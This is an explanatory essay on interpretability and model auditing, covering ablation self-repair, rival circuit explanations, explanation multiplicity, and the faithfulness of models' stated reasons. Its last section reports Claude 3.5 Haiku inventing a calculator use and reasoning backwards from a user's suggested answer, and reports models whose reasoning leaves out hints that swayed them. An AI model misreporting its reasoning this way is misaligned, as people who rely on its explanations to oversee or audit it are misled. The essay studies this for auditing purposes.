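*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. A component's total effect is the change in the output when researchers alter the component and let everything downstream respond. Its direct effect is the change when they alter the component but hold all the others at their original values.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the score of the answer "refuse". When the examiner removes it, a previously inactive backup adds 1.6, so the score falls by only 0.4. The component's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.4. The difference of 1.6 is due to self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation.

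An ablation can also give 0.4 for a quite different reason:

| Situation | Component adds | Other part adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, model intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, component removed | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Suppressor, model intact | 2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Suppressor, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model with a backup, the component supplied the entire score, so 0.4 badly understates what it did. In the model with a suppressor, a later part cancels most of whatever the component adds, so 0.4 is a fair figure for its net contribution. The direct effect is 2 in both models. The examiner can't tell from either number which situation she is in, so she also has to look at what the other part was doing before the removal.

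### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first documented backups in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying of her name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. Mary's lead over John in log-odds fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, or from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

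McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found the same thing on a larger scale, in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they overwrote an attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and late layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Some researchers had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model's developers had not used it.

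In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and its size varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's own direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. An examiner therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

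Some of the compensation comes from heads that suppress predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers promote "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When the heads that copy Mary's name are removed, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so they lower her name's score less. Two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons with a similar role, but different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For one head they studied closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

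Rescaling also offsets part of a removed head's effect. Before computing its final scores, a transformer rescales the token's state to a standard size. Suppose an answer has a score of 15, and an examiner removes a last-layer head whose direct effect is 0.5. If the state shrinks by about 2%, rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 1.02, and the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component took over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

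Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation seen after a part is removed comes from units that were already counteracting it in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually reduced the signal from these neurons and measured how 81 later neurons and similar units responded. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 of them in the opposite direction. A backup that switched on only when needed would have done nothing at first and then jumped.

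The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, which Gong and colleagues describe as dormant, were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. Both facts fit a gradual response better than an on-off switch. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup response grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero.

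Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one position in the text, and the response stopped being proportional when they pushed the neurons far outside their normal range. But the strength of a unit's response correlated with how closely the model's fixed weights tied it to the main neurons (a rank correlation of 0.73), so an examiner may be able to use the weights to predict where compensation will occur before removing anything.

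### Twelve neurons and 4,096 subsets

Self-repair can make an important part look unimportant. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by treating a group of components as *the* cause because changing it changed the answer. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary. It uses smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have few enough subsets (2¹², or 4,096) to test every one.

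The main experiment used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from asking the model only the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as changed if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar".

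| Model | Questions | Full group changes the answer | Smallest subset that does | Non-overlapping subsets that each do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Altering twelve random neurons never changed an answer. Altering the full group did in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer when altered on their own. Two examiners could therefore have named different groups and both been right that altering theirs changes the answer.

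The loan vote helps to explain this. A two-to-one vote has two decisive sets that don't overlap, one for each "yes" model. After a unanimous vote, the decisive sets are pairs, and any two of them share a member. Yavuz found a similar pattern. When the right answer's lead over the alternative was below 4, non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, whether an explanation looks unique depends partly on how confident the model was. (Uniqueness is a wider problem, which also affects explanations of whole circuits.)

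Another of Yavuz's experiments is more troubling for anyone who wants to write a testing standard. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons by setting them to zero and measuring the damage. This group passed the usual checks:

- Zeroing it cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons cut it by about 0%.
- The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly to their joint effect.
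- The pattern held when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and on ten new questions the same neurons still cut the lead by 24%.

A certifier who required all of this might well approve the unsupported claim that these neurons hold what the model knows about capitals. When Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model depends on, but there was no evidence that this signal had anything to do with Paris or Stockholm.

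The neurons in the two-step experiment did respond to content. Copying in values from a different two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the answer and did not require "Simba" in particular. The groups were also fairly specific to their questions. Changing the same neurons typically removed 9% to 18% of the lead on other questions, compared with more than 150% on their own questions, where removing more than 100% changes the answer.

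Yavuz calls the results pilot-scale. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and the interventions affected only the last token of each prompt. The selection method favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could have missed some that matter only in combination. Yavuz also identified the non-overlapping subsets from the scores, without checking what text the models would generate.

### What the remedies cost

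The remedy that needs the least computation is to measure direct effects. If researchers hold the final rescaling fixed, a single run gives the direct effect of every component on the answer. They remove nothing, so no backup responds. But direct effects leave out everything a component does through later components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A component's direct effect is also still measured as 2 when a suppressor reduces its contribution to 0.4. And the measure depends on a situation in which the component is gone but the backup behaves as if it were still there, like the one in which Billy's accurate throw misses.

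Ablating the component and its backup together avoids that oddity, because the score then falls by the full 2. But the examiner must first find the backup among many possible groups. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 trios and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of all sizes. Yavuz's exhaustive method takes 4,096 tests for 12 neurons and more than a trillion for 40, and a single layer of a modern model has thousands of neurons.

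An examiner cannot always shorten the list by studying the intact model, either. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have exactly the same activity, sensitivity and individual ablation effect as a part that does nothing. Their method removes a known set of components and measures how much more effect ablating each remaining component has. The work increases only in proportion to the number of components. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model.

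However, the examiner has to know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from the wrong three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. Across a wider range of tasks, the method's rankings correlated only weakly with direct measurements of self-repair (0.12 on average).

A third option is to replace a component's values with realistic ones instead of zeroing them. Ahmad and colleagues show how far zero can be from a component's usual values. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart. The false statement puts the neuron 1 below the midpoint of 5, while zeroing puts it 5 below, so zeroing is a much stronger intervention than making the statement false. Using the neuron's average value is gentler, but the average may still be far from the midpoint for any particular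 pair of statements. Values taken from another prompt depend on which prompt the examiner picks. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts because individual replacements gave noisy results. With 15 replacements each, testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 154,440 runs for one prompt.

Replacing a component's value with its value from another input can also hide what the component does. If a component adds the same push towards "refuse" to every loan application, swapping in its value from another application has no effect, even though the bank would approve more people without it. Zeroing the component helps explain why the model refuses as many people as it does, while swapping its value helps explain why this applicant fared differently from others. An explanation that rests on an ablation needs to state which replacement the examiner used, because the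 same component can look essential under one and irrelevant under the other.

To test the claim that the model never uses nationality, an examiner may do better to change the nationality in the application than to remove components. The change reaches both the main components and any backups, so self-repair can't hide its effect. But the application may also give the applicant's place of birth. If either detail is enough to trigger a refusal, changing one at a time will show no effect, as with the two fires.

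## When several explanations fit the same behaviour

An explanation of a behaviour can be accurate and still omit another mechanism that would have produced the same behaviour on its own. Interpretability researchers face this problem when they look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains, but more than one circuit may pass this test.

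An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of an explanation that isn't identifiable. Two components, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A reproduces the output perfectly with B switched off, and B does the same with A switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one explains the output, because A and B are the same size.

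A stricter test can single out one explanation. Suppose the input is 1 and the examiner forces A to 0. The full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0, so it fails. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is forced to 0, which leaves only the circuit with both components. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on the standard as well as on the network.

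### Where and what

A and B do the same thing, so examiners disagree only about where the computation happens. In other cases, they can also disagree about what the computation is.

Suppose part of a bank's model flags an application when the payslip and the tax return disagree about whether the applicant has a job. If each document is recorded as 1 for "employed" or 0 for "not employed", the flag should be 1 when exactly one of these inputs is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The model might check that at least one document shows employment and that they don't both show it. Or it could check whether only the payslip shows employment, and separately whether only the tax return does. Both algorithms give the correct flag for all four combinations of inputs.

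Looking inside the network may not settle the matter. Imagine that two of its neurons have these activities:

| Payslip | Tax return | First neuron | Second neuron | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If an examiner counts 1 or more as "on" for the first neuron, and only 3 as "on" for the second, she will conclude that the first detects "at least one" and the second detects "both". If she swaps the cut-offs, the neurons swap roles. If she counts 2 or more as "on" for both, the first neuron passes on the tax return and the second the payslip, and a later layer must compare them. All three readings fit every row. The first two place the same algorithm in different neurons, while the third is a different algorithm.

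### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of this type a real network allows. They trained a network to compute XOR, using only two hidden layers of three neurons each so that they could list every circuit. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

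Researchers usually search for explanations in one of two directions, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found all 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, then listed every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the neurons' activities. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

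The second direction is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons whose states follow its steps. To test a match, researchers overwrite those neurons with values from another input and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them on neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The test already involves interventions, so intervening, which worked for A and B, is not enough here.

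Not all of the 45,543 explanations differ in meaningful ways, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. A preference for sparse circuits would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Their count also omits explanations in which several neurons together form one gate.

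They then repeated the experiment with other logic functions and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

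Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model uses its components for far more than four tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than the counts from toy networks suggest. But a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

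For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few connections in common can be almost equally faithful to the same behaviour. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the lender example, in which weights of 3, 5, 8 and 11 reached 16 in two ways. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference between those results doesn't change the answer. The proof doesn't show that researchers' methods will find these rival circuits.

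### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for rival explanations in five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy from a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. A program called ACDC dropped the connections whose removal barely changed the model's output, leaving a circuit. Three runs for each model and condition, each with fresh words, produced 75 circuits.

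Overlap here means the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare words by one mechanism and common words by another.

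To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the supposedly specialised connections helped the other bands almost as much. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. They also transplanted a model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In those four models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time.

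A method that always reported "same mechanism" would also give these results, so Makou and colleagues built a test case with two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of them relied on separate parts for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference, at least in a model built to have one. In a second task, matching verbs to subjects, the Pythia circuits again differed in structure but carried over well between bands.

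The individual circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Their circuits also don't distinguish positions in the text, so they could miss differences that depend on position.

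In this case, the examiners would agree on what the model does but disagree about which connections do it. An examiner who certified a list of connections in the largest model could not expect a colleague to reproduce it, because only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on a band. Both could still report that the model finds the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copies the next word. The connections common to all conditions included many of the attention heads that earlier research had linked to that mechanism.

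The two examiners would also have to agree on what "keeping a circuit" means. Some researchers keep only the selected connections, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component that has a selected one. In the largest model, this choice alone changed the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points.

### Two published accounts of one network

Researchers have also disagreed in print about what one network does. The network combines reorderings of five items, of which there are 120. Doing one reordering and then another gives the same result as some single reordering, and the network has to output that single reordering for any given pair.

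Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does this by multiplying square matrices. On their account, it looks up a matrix ρ(a) for the one reordering and ρ(b) for the other, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

tr[ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹]

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal and ρ(c)⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. For the matrices that best matched the network's outputs, it works out as the number of items that c puts in the right place, minus one.

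Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it multiplies matrices only to track whether a reordering is odd or even. On their account, its neurons check whether the result belongs to certain sets, called cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that put item 1 in position 5. The network then favours the answer that shares the most sets with the correct one.

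With three items, it is easy to see why the outputs could not settle this. Suppose the correct answer is BAC:

| Candidate answer | Items in the right place |
|---|---|
| BAC | 3 |
| ABC, BCA, CAB | 1 |
| ACB, CBA | 0 |

The matrix formula ranks the candidates in this order. Counting the shared sets gives the same ranking, because each item in the right place is one shared set.

Chughtai and colleagues had evidence beyond the network's outputs. They reported that its first layer worked as a lookup table for the matrices, that its neurons computed the product, and that removing the parts their account needed destroyed performance while removing the other parts did not. Stander and colleagues replied that most of this evidence fitted their own account equally well, and that they could not reproduce the rest. They also found that the network's errors shrank when they replaced the function its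 neurons apply to their inputs with one that ignores the sign. Stander and colleagues' account explains this result, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The network does contain the matrices, which act by rearranging a small fixed set of learned vectors. A neuron has both of the properties the teams saw if and only if it is built from such a set.

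Wu and colleagues tested the three accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. If an account is right, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a high accuracy with less work. The program must also allow for every way the real network departs from the account, so a vague account gives no useful guarantee. In 100 trained networks, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. The account based on sets never guaranteed more than 0%, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account because it leaves a key step unexplained.

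The new account also guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100 networks, and inspection showed that many of those networks depart from it. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the account based on sets could not describe, and the results again seemed to support that account. An examiner who relied on those interventions would have approved a false explanation of that network.

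*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute as a reason to audit interpretability research. The dispute is less hopeless than the XOR case, where all the rival explanations passed perfectly, because a stricter test separated the accounts. But that required a third team, a network with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

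### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

A company that files an explanation with a regulator will probably not have three research teams. It will have one analyst, who has to choose a method and its settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the filed statement depends on those choices. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

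- the objective used to score connections (7 options)
- how to overwrite the connections left out of the circuit (7)
- which altered prompts supply the replacement values, for the five overwriting methods that need them (4)
- how to measure the circuit's performance (4)
- the threshold that decides how large the circuit must be (3)
- the wording of the prompts (2)
- the random sample of prompts (5)

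These make 18,480 combinations. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, so the remaining 7,561 yielded a claim.

A fixed rule, written as code before the main experiment, then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical file that the AI Act requires. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Nine different statements came out:

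| Main location | Size | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers | Sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers | Moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers | Distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers | Sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | | 9.0% |

Mahale summarises such a table with two numbers. The modal share is the share of the commonest statement, here 41.1%. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random yield different statements:

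F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that yielded a particular statement, and the sum runs over the statements.

If five of ten analysts file one statement, three file another and two file a third, the modal share is 0.5. The ten analysts form 45 pairs. Ten pairs agree on the first statement, three on the second and one on the third, so 31 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. In the experiment the flip rate was 73.2%, and with nine statements it could not have been much higher than 89%.

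Mahale proposes allowing a company to file a claim only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the certifier will tolerate. The company would have to list in advance every choice a competent analyst could defend, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report how many analyses produced nothing. With a tolerance of 20%, the loosest Mahale considered, eight of the ten analysts would have to file the same statement. The GPT-2 claim reached 41.1% and failed. Simpler statements also failed, including one that had only two possible versions and was meant for the people affected by a decision.

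A certifier could apply this rule without deciding which analyst is right. That makes the rule practical, but passing it doesn't prove a claim correct, because ten analysts who share a bad method will agree. A company could also raise the share of analysts who file the most common statement by leaving awkward options off its list, so someone would have to check the list. And a claim can pass while disagreement remains common. If eight analysts file one statement and the other two each file a different one, 17 of the 45 pairs of analysts (38%) still disagree.

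### How much of the disagreement is real

Part of the 73.2% flip rate comes from circuit size, which was part of the statement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

That average combines very different results for large and small circuits. When the statement still included size, circuits with 5,000 or more connections all yielded the same statement, while at each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed. The agreement among the large circuits is not reassuring, because random circuits of that size also all yielded a single statement. A circuit that includes a large part of the network will touch nearly every component, whatever method the analyst uses.

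The smallest circuits were also inaccurate, failing on nearly half the examples. Accuracy rose with size, from about 51% to 95%, and a third of the 7,561 claims came from circuits with only ten connections. A careful certifier would reject such an inaccurate explanation before asking whether other analysts agreed with it, so the flip rate among explanations good enough to file might be lower than 73.2%. The circuits the methods found still agreed more often than random ones did. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

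No single choice was responsible. Fixing the measure of performance lowered the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing any other choice left it above 70%. The random sample of prompts made almost no difference. This agrees with *CircuitKIT* (2026), where circuits found with one method and fixed settings had overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across random seeds, although that study compared whole components, which are easier to match than connections. But repeatable circuits are not necessarily faithful. All twelve circuits in *CircuitKIT* scored at least 0.91 on one test, but their scores on another ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

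Makou's results raise the possibility that all of Mahale's circuits are one mechanism, and that the statements differ only because each analysis caught a different part of it. If so, the circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, and the figure stayed below 0.05 at every size.

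The circuits were therefore not interchangeable. This is compatible with the results of Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and changed only the input words. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Together, the two studies suggest that changing the words mostly changes which connections an analyst credits, while changing the method can produce circuits that behave differently.

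The choice of prompts may affect which circuit an analyst finds more when the prompts differ in structure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that gives more stable circuits across new samples of the same kind of prompt, but finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. An analyst who averages over templates may therefore describe a mixture of circuits that the model never uses.

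Mahale tested one small model on one task. A second experiment, on Pythia-160M, was planned but had not been run as of August 2026. The 73.2% figure gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real analysts would favour some over others. It measures how far apart defensible analyses of GPT-2 small can be, and there is no basis yet for applying it to a bank's model.

### When rival explanations are harmless

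Some philosophers would accept rival explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same organism in terms of molecules, cells and organs, and no single level is the correct one. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, understanding a complex system often takes several models that serve different purposes.

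Different explanations of the same behaviour can all be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler model whose outputs stay close to the circuit's, and notes that the result depends on how much detail one keeps. At one extreme, a circuit is an interpretation of itself. "The model compares two documents" and a full description of the neurons that do so can both be true. So can the rival sufficient reasons in the unanimous loan vote, and the explanations based on non-overlapping groups of neurons in Yavuz's experiments.

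Méloux and colleagues ruled out this kind of harmless variety by fixing the purpose and the type of simplification before they counted explanations. They also discuss the more pragmatic reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

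The choice between explanations that fit the same behaviour matters when they imply different repairs. Suppose a bank wants its model to stop flagging applicants whose payslip shows a job too recent to appear on their tax return. If the model checks separately for "payslip yes, tax return no" and "tax return yes, payslip no", an engineer can switch off the first check and keep the second. If it instead checks for "at least one" and "not both", switching off either check would change how the model treats other applicants. Both explanations fit every application the bank has ever received, but they predict different results from the repair.

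Mahale's two most common statements conflict more openly, because a behaviour can't lie mainly in the early layers and also mainly in the late ones. Both become true if each is limited to the claim that a certain method, with certain settings, found a circuit mainly in those layers. A certifier could sign either of these narrower statements, but a regulator would learn much less from it about where to look for a fault.

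Further tests can eliminate some rival explanations. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes and not only its correct answers. Many circuits that closely matched the correct answers missed most of the errors. If someone contests a refusal because the model made a mistake, a circuit that gives the correct answer in her case can't explain that mistake. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing the errors as necessary but not sufficient, and more than one circuit could pass the test.

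## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

Language models readily write plain-English explanations of how they reached an output, but a convincing explanation may not be faithful to what the model actually did. If these explanations were reliably faithful, examiners would have less need to analyze the models' circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The attribution graph for the answer shows two parallel paths instead. One estimates the size of the sum and arrives at roughly 92. The other deals only with the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

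Haiku's description was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so the lack of a carrying step in this one doesn't prove that the model never carried. But the graph clearly includes the rough estimate, which the description leaves out. An examiner who saw only Haiku's answers could not have caught this omission, because carrying the 1 gives the same sum.

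Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying, but it learned to add through many small adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. Those adjustments could produce any method that worked.

### Before the answer and after it

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought. If x is the prompt and y the answer, the two cases look like this:

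- Reasoning r comes first: r = g(x), then y = f(x, r)
- Justification e comes afterwards: y = f(x), then e = g(x, y)

A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but reasoning written before the answer can, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The answer still depends directly on x, however, so the model can also reach it without using the written reasoning. Attention heads also use the internal states of earlier tokens, so information can pass from one step to the next without appearing in the text.

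A language model computes thousands of numbers for every token it produces, and its stated reasons are not a direct record of that computation. The model could in principle justify an answer accurately, because its attention heads can access the internal states that produced the answer, but ordinary training does little to encourage accurate reports of those states.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that came before an answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed Haiku working out the square root of 64, in line with its text. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. (The researchers could not rule out one that the graph had missed.)

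They then told Haiku that the user had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. This time it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (the true value is about 0.755) and multiplied by 5 to reach 4. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by working backwards, dividing the user's answer of 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by.

The final step of that calculation was sound, and the answer may have followed from the 0.8. But Haiku used 0.8 only because it led to 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at those answers, while in the square-root problem it still found that the root of 64 is 8. The graph could not show why Haiku had used the suggestion at all, because that depended on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the example was somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

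### Planted hints and changed inputs

In a hint test, the examiner asks the model a question with and without an added hint. If the hint changes the answer, she checks whether the explanation mentions it. Anyone who can run the model can do this test, because it requires no access to the model's internals. Suppose the bank's language model recommends approving a loan, but recommends refusal once someone adds "A senior colleague thinks we should refuse" to the file. If its explanation cites the applicant's two job changes but not the colleague's opinion, it leaves out something that changed the recommendation.

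Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which complicates the test. A model that recommends approval 60% of the time for the same application will give different recommendations in 48% of pairs of runs, even without a hint. The examiner has to either make the model always choose its most likely token or run each version many times.

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted hints and found that models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering and found that their written reasoning often omitted hints they had used. Both studies tested models that have since been superseded, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is today.

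Tests of this kind can also be too easy to pass. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the 2025 test looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint would get full marks, even if most of the hints had made no difference. They use a measure called Phi-CCT, which also counts the cases where the hint had no effect:

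φ = (a·d − b·c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of cases where the hint changed the answer and the explanation mentioned it, and b is the number where the hint changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it. The counts c and d are the same for cases where the hint had no effect, with c for those where the explanation mentioned it and d for those where it didn't. Suppose a hint changes 50 of 100 recommendations, and the model mentions it in 30 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. The older test would give 60%. Phi-CCT gives (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60), or about 0.41. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it changed the answer would score 1, and a model that always mentioned it would score 0.

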